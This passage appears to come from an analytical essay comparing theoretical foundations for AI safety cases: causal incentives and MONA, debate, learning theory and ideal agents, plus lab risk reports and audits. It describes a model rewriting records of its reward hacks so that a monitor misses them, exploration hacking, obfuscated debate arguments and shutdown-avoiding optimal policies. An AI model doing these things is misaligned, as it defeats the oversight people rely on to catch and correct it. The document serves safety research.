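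The company then had Mythos Preview rewrite records of detected hacks to make them less noticeable. None escaped a severe rating when the model had one attempt at each, but about 40% did when it had up to ten rounds and access to the monitor's reasoning. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because the company doesn't train models against this monitor. But that test is more relevant to MONA, where the overseer's approval is part of the reward, so training could gradually lead a model to whatever the overseer fails to notice.

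A better overseer would improve both safety and performance. Heath concludes from his experiments with learned approval that the main engineering problem is now to build overseers that are reliable and also far-sighted enough to be useful.

For the last premise, the company could limit what the agent can do. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a research agent that works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, after which the developers reset the data centre. The paper compares the agent's error rate with Z, the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. With invented numbers, an agent that takes 2,000 actions between resets and errs in at most 0.5% of them makes at most 10 errors. The developers then have to show that 10 errors can't cause such an outcome, even if the agent chooses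 the worst possible ones.

MONA's theorem doesn't provide an error rate, so the company would have to estimate one from tests. An agent with no incentive to set up later rewards could still delete the wrong files.

### How much does the theorem add?

Suppose the company is 95% confident in each of the other five premises and treats them as independent. If the theorem is certain, the company's confidence in the whole argument is 0.95⁵, or about 77.4%. Now suppose the company relied instead on the informal reasoning that training can't reinforce an early step for a later reward it never receives, and was 99% sure of that. Its confidence would be about 76.6%, so the formal proof adds only about 0.8 percentage points.

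Formal analysis is more useful when intuition is unreliable. In the grade-prediction example, it showed that a predictor could have an incentive to respond to race even though race wasn't one of its inputs. Developers most need such analysis for fitted reward models and for learners that adapt to one another, where intuition is also unreliable, but the existing criteria don't cover these cases.

There is still a good case that causal incentive analysis comes closer to real training than most alignment theory. It studies the training objective, which developers choose and can change. It can rule out an incentive without numerical estimates, and designers can check many of the causal diagram's arrows against their own code. Its central concept also appears in a theorem about a method that researchers have tested by training language models.

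The analysis also fits established safety practice in that developers can use it before training. They can draw a causal diagram and change the objective if the diagram shows an unwanted path. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises work on alignment safety cases for focusing on justifying a finished system, whereas engineers in other industries use a safety case to reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

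Practical uses remain few, however. Carey hoped in 2024 that incentive concepts would provide specifications for future agents and help with legal and ethical analysis. His thesis contains worked examples but no experiments on AI systems, and its last chapter discusses where causal models of incentives succeed and fail as a model of AI safety. Researchers have tested most of the related training methods only in small simulations, and even MONA's inventors advised against using it for 2025 systems.

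### A fuller argument from debate

The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues is more complete than anything published about causal incentives. They describe it as the first such sketch to use theory about training, rather than test results, as its central evidence. The training method is debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge decides who wins. Debate is meant to reward honest answers the most, even if the judge couldn't have found the answer alone.

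The theory comes from computational complexity. If the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, a judge with limited time can settle any question in a very large class called NEXP, which contains problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to check. Real debaters have limited computing power, so a dishonest one can escape defeat by using an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find in a reasonable time. Buhl and colleagues propose a version of debate that they believe avoids this problem, in which one system breaks its answer into smaller claims and the other assigns each claim a probability.

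Their argument has four main claims:

- Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could do better with a different policy.
- In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
- Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit.
- Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Each claim has gaps, which Buhl and colleagues mark on their diagrams. The first claim needs evidence that the debaters aren't exploration hacking, which means avoiding good strategies so that training doesn't reinforce them. Nobody yet knows how to get strong evidence of this. The second claim depends on human judges not making large systematic errors, and on answers not changing when the probabilities shift slightly. Buhl and colleagues leave the evidence for that stability blank. They don't think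 the sketch can currently support a strong argument for any system.

They call this reasoning an "asymptotic guarantee" and note that Google DeepMind's safety plan calls it an "incentives" argument. The plan uses the term differently, for any argument that high performance in training implies approximate alignment, whether or not it uses a causal diagram.

Debate rewards honesty, so its safety case works only if training gets close to the best strategy. MONA's argument relies on the agent having no incentive to influence later rewards. It doesn't depend on how close the agent is to optimal, so it avoids one of the hardest problems in the debate case. But it supports a weaker conclusion, because an agent without that incentive may still be dishonest. Exploration also matters for MONA if the agent starts with a bad motive, since training can't penalise behaviour that the agent never tries.

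Debate has also led to experiments with language models. According to Buhl and colleagues, debates between people or language models made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked. So far, debate hasn't improved judges' accuracy when the difference in information was small or absent.

### Learning theory and ideal agents

Learning theory offers guarantees about how well a system will do on cases it hasn't seen. A standard result applies to a model chosen from a finite set H after training on n independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

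true error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

where |H| is the number of models in the set. For a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, ln|H| is about 11 billion. With a million examples, the square root is about 74, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. If developers instead test one finished model on a million new examples, |H| is 1, and the square root is about 0.0015 for δ = 0.01. This is precise enough to be useful, but only if the cases the model meets in use resemble the tests. Researchers have found tighter bounds for some language models, but a model that behaves well until it sees a rare opportunity could still pass.

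Another kind of guarantee allows for changing conditions by retraining the system as it works. Buhl and colleagues use one that Christiano discussed in 2021. Suppose that no decision can cost more than ρ and that developers retrain the system every k steps. With a perfect training objective, total losses compared with an aligned system can then stay within an amount proportional to

ρ · k · √T

after T steps. If ρ is 1, k is 10 and the constant of proportionality is 1, the limit is 1,000 after 10,000 steps, or 0.1 per step. After a million steps it is 10,000, or 0.01 per step. The developers don't need to know anything about the system's motives. But if one decision could cause a catastrophe, ρ is enormous and the limit no longer reassures anyone.

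A third body of theory starts from ideal agents. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, for example, considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, which no computer could do exactly. In 2021, Alex Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments, optimal policies for most reward functions keep a range of options available, which often means avoiding shutdown. Results like this explain why a wide range of goals could be dangerous, but they don't show which goals a particular training process produces. Causal incentive analysis is also about optimal agents, but it starts from an objective that developers have written.

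| Theory | Main subject | Numbers needed | What designers can inspect | Experiments on language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal incentives | Training objective | None to rule out an incentive | Links in the training code | MONA |
| Debate | Training game and its equilibrium | Error rate and size of possible harm | Rules of the game, but not convergence | Accuracy of judges |
| Learning theory | Performance on new cases | Amount of data, error rates, cost of mistakes | Data and tests, but not all future cases | Mostly accuracy, not motives |
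| Ideal agents | Optimal behaviour for a given goal | Often none | Little, since nobody writes a trained model's goals in code | Mostly indirect |

By these tests, causal incentive analysis comes closest to a safety argument when the aim is only to show that a training objective doesn't reward a particular kind of influence. Debate comes closer to an argument that a whole system is safe, but more of its premises are unproved.

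### What laboratories rely on

As of December 2026, no laboratory appears to have published a safety case that uses a graphical incentive result to support a premise. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* comes closest because it includes MONA among its methods. The plan is to build an aligned model through better oversight and training and, as a second line of defence, to limit harm from a misaligned one through monitoring and access control. The paper briefly outlines how these parts could fit into a safety case.

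Anthropic made an informal argument from incentives in its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, writing that its training tasks were generally too narrow to reward a model for seeking power. The company knew of no precise definition of narrowness, so it gave Claude Opus 4.5 the full training code and had it score each training environment from 0 to 100 for the danger of rewarding power-seeking. One question was whether gaining resources or influence would help a model get a high reward. Apart from a few environments where the grader failed to run, none scored above 18.

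That question is in effect about a control incentive. A diagram could answer it for environments where the task has no connection to outside resources, because no path would run through those resources to the reward. If a model could use extra computing power to solve a problem, the path would exist, but the diagram wouldn't show how much the model stood to gain. Claude's scores are meant to estimate that gain. They are weaker evidence than a proof, because nobody has established how well a language model makes such estimates, and Claude was judging the training of its own successor.

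Besides incentives, Anthropic's case relied on experience with similar models, tests of the new model's behaviour, limits on its ability to hide bad goals, and safeguards. For its April update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic repeated the check for power-seeking incentives, and staff who reviewed the highest-scoring environments found nothing concerning. But a separate review for reward hacks had not caught every faulty environment before training.

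Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims. The first is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately. Much of the case depends on this, because an absence of observed misbehaviour is reassuring only if the models couldn't have hidden it. The report also makes the weaker claim that training is "somewhat unlikely" to have produced unknown, pervasive misalignment.

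In September, after cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed such severe misalignment. It added tests for the behaviours involved, including a hacking challenge with no permitted solution, and renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour. The company therefore does consider incentives, but it looks for them by reviewing environments and observing models instead of proving theorems.

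The independent evaluator METR has reviewed several of these arguments. METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 report using its own measurements of the model's abilities and nonpublic evidence from Anthropic. Its review of the August report was lighter and used only Anthropic's internal version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

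An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited becomes weaker as models improve. The theorem about MONA doesn't, because a path missing from the causal diagram stays missing however capable the agent becomes. But the premise that overseers catch harmful steps does become weaker, because a more capable agent may be better at misleading them.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' safety claims are too general for outsiders to confirm or disprove. In her view, no company makes public claims that cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence so that other scientists can judge it for themselves.

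The claim that later rewards don't reach earlier updates would meet part of this demand, because an investigator with access to the code could test it. Outsiders usually lack that access. Anthropic removed some details of its training from the published Mythos Preview update to protect its intellectual property.

### Causal auditing

Lee Sharkey and colleagues at Apollo Research proposed a broader way to organise such investigations in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2024). They start with the harm an AI system could do and work backwards through its causes. The immediate causes include the system's abilities, its tendencies, and its opportunities to affect the world. Earlier causes include training data, training design, security, and deployment decisions. Auditors would examine every part of this chain, and would do so more thoroughly for systems that are more capable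 and have more opportunities to do harm.

This is a causal analysis in the ordinary sense, without formal decision and utility nodes. For the coding agent, auditors could audit training by checking the code and how the company chose its checkpoint, test the model for motives from other sources, and audit deployment by examining how much damage the agent could do. The company could use an influence diagram for the part of the audit that concerns rewards. For the rest, auditors can use Sharkey and colleagues' framework to decide where to look, but it has no theorem that turns their findings into a guarantee.
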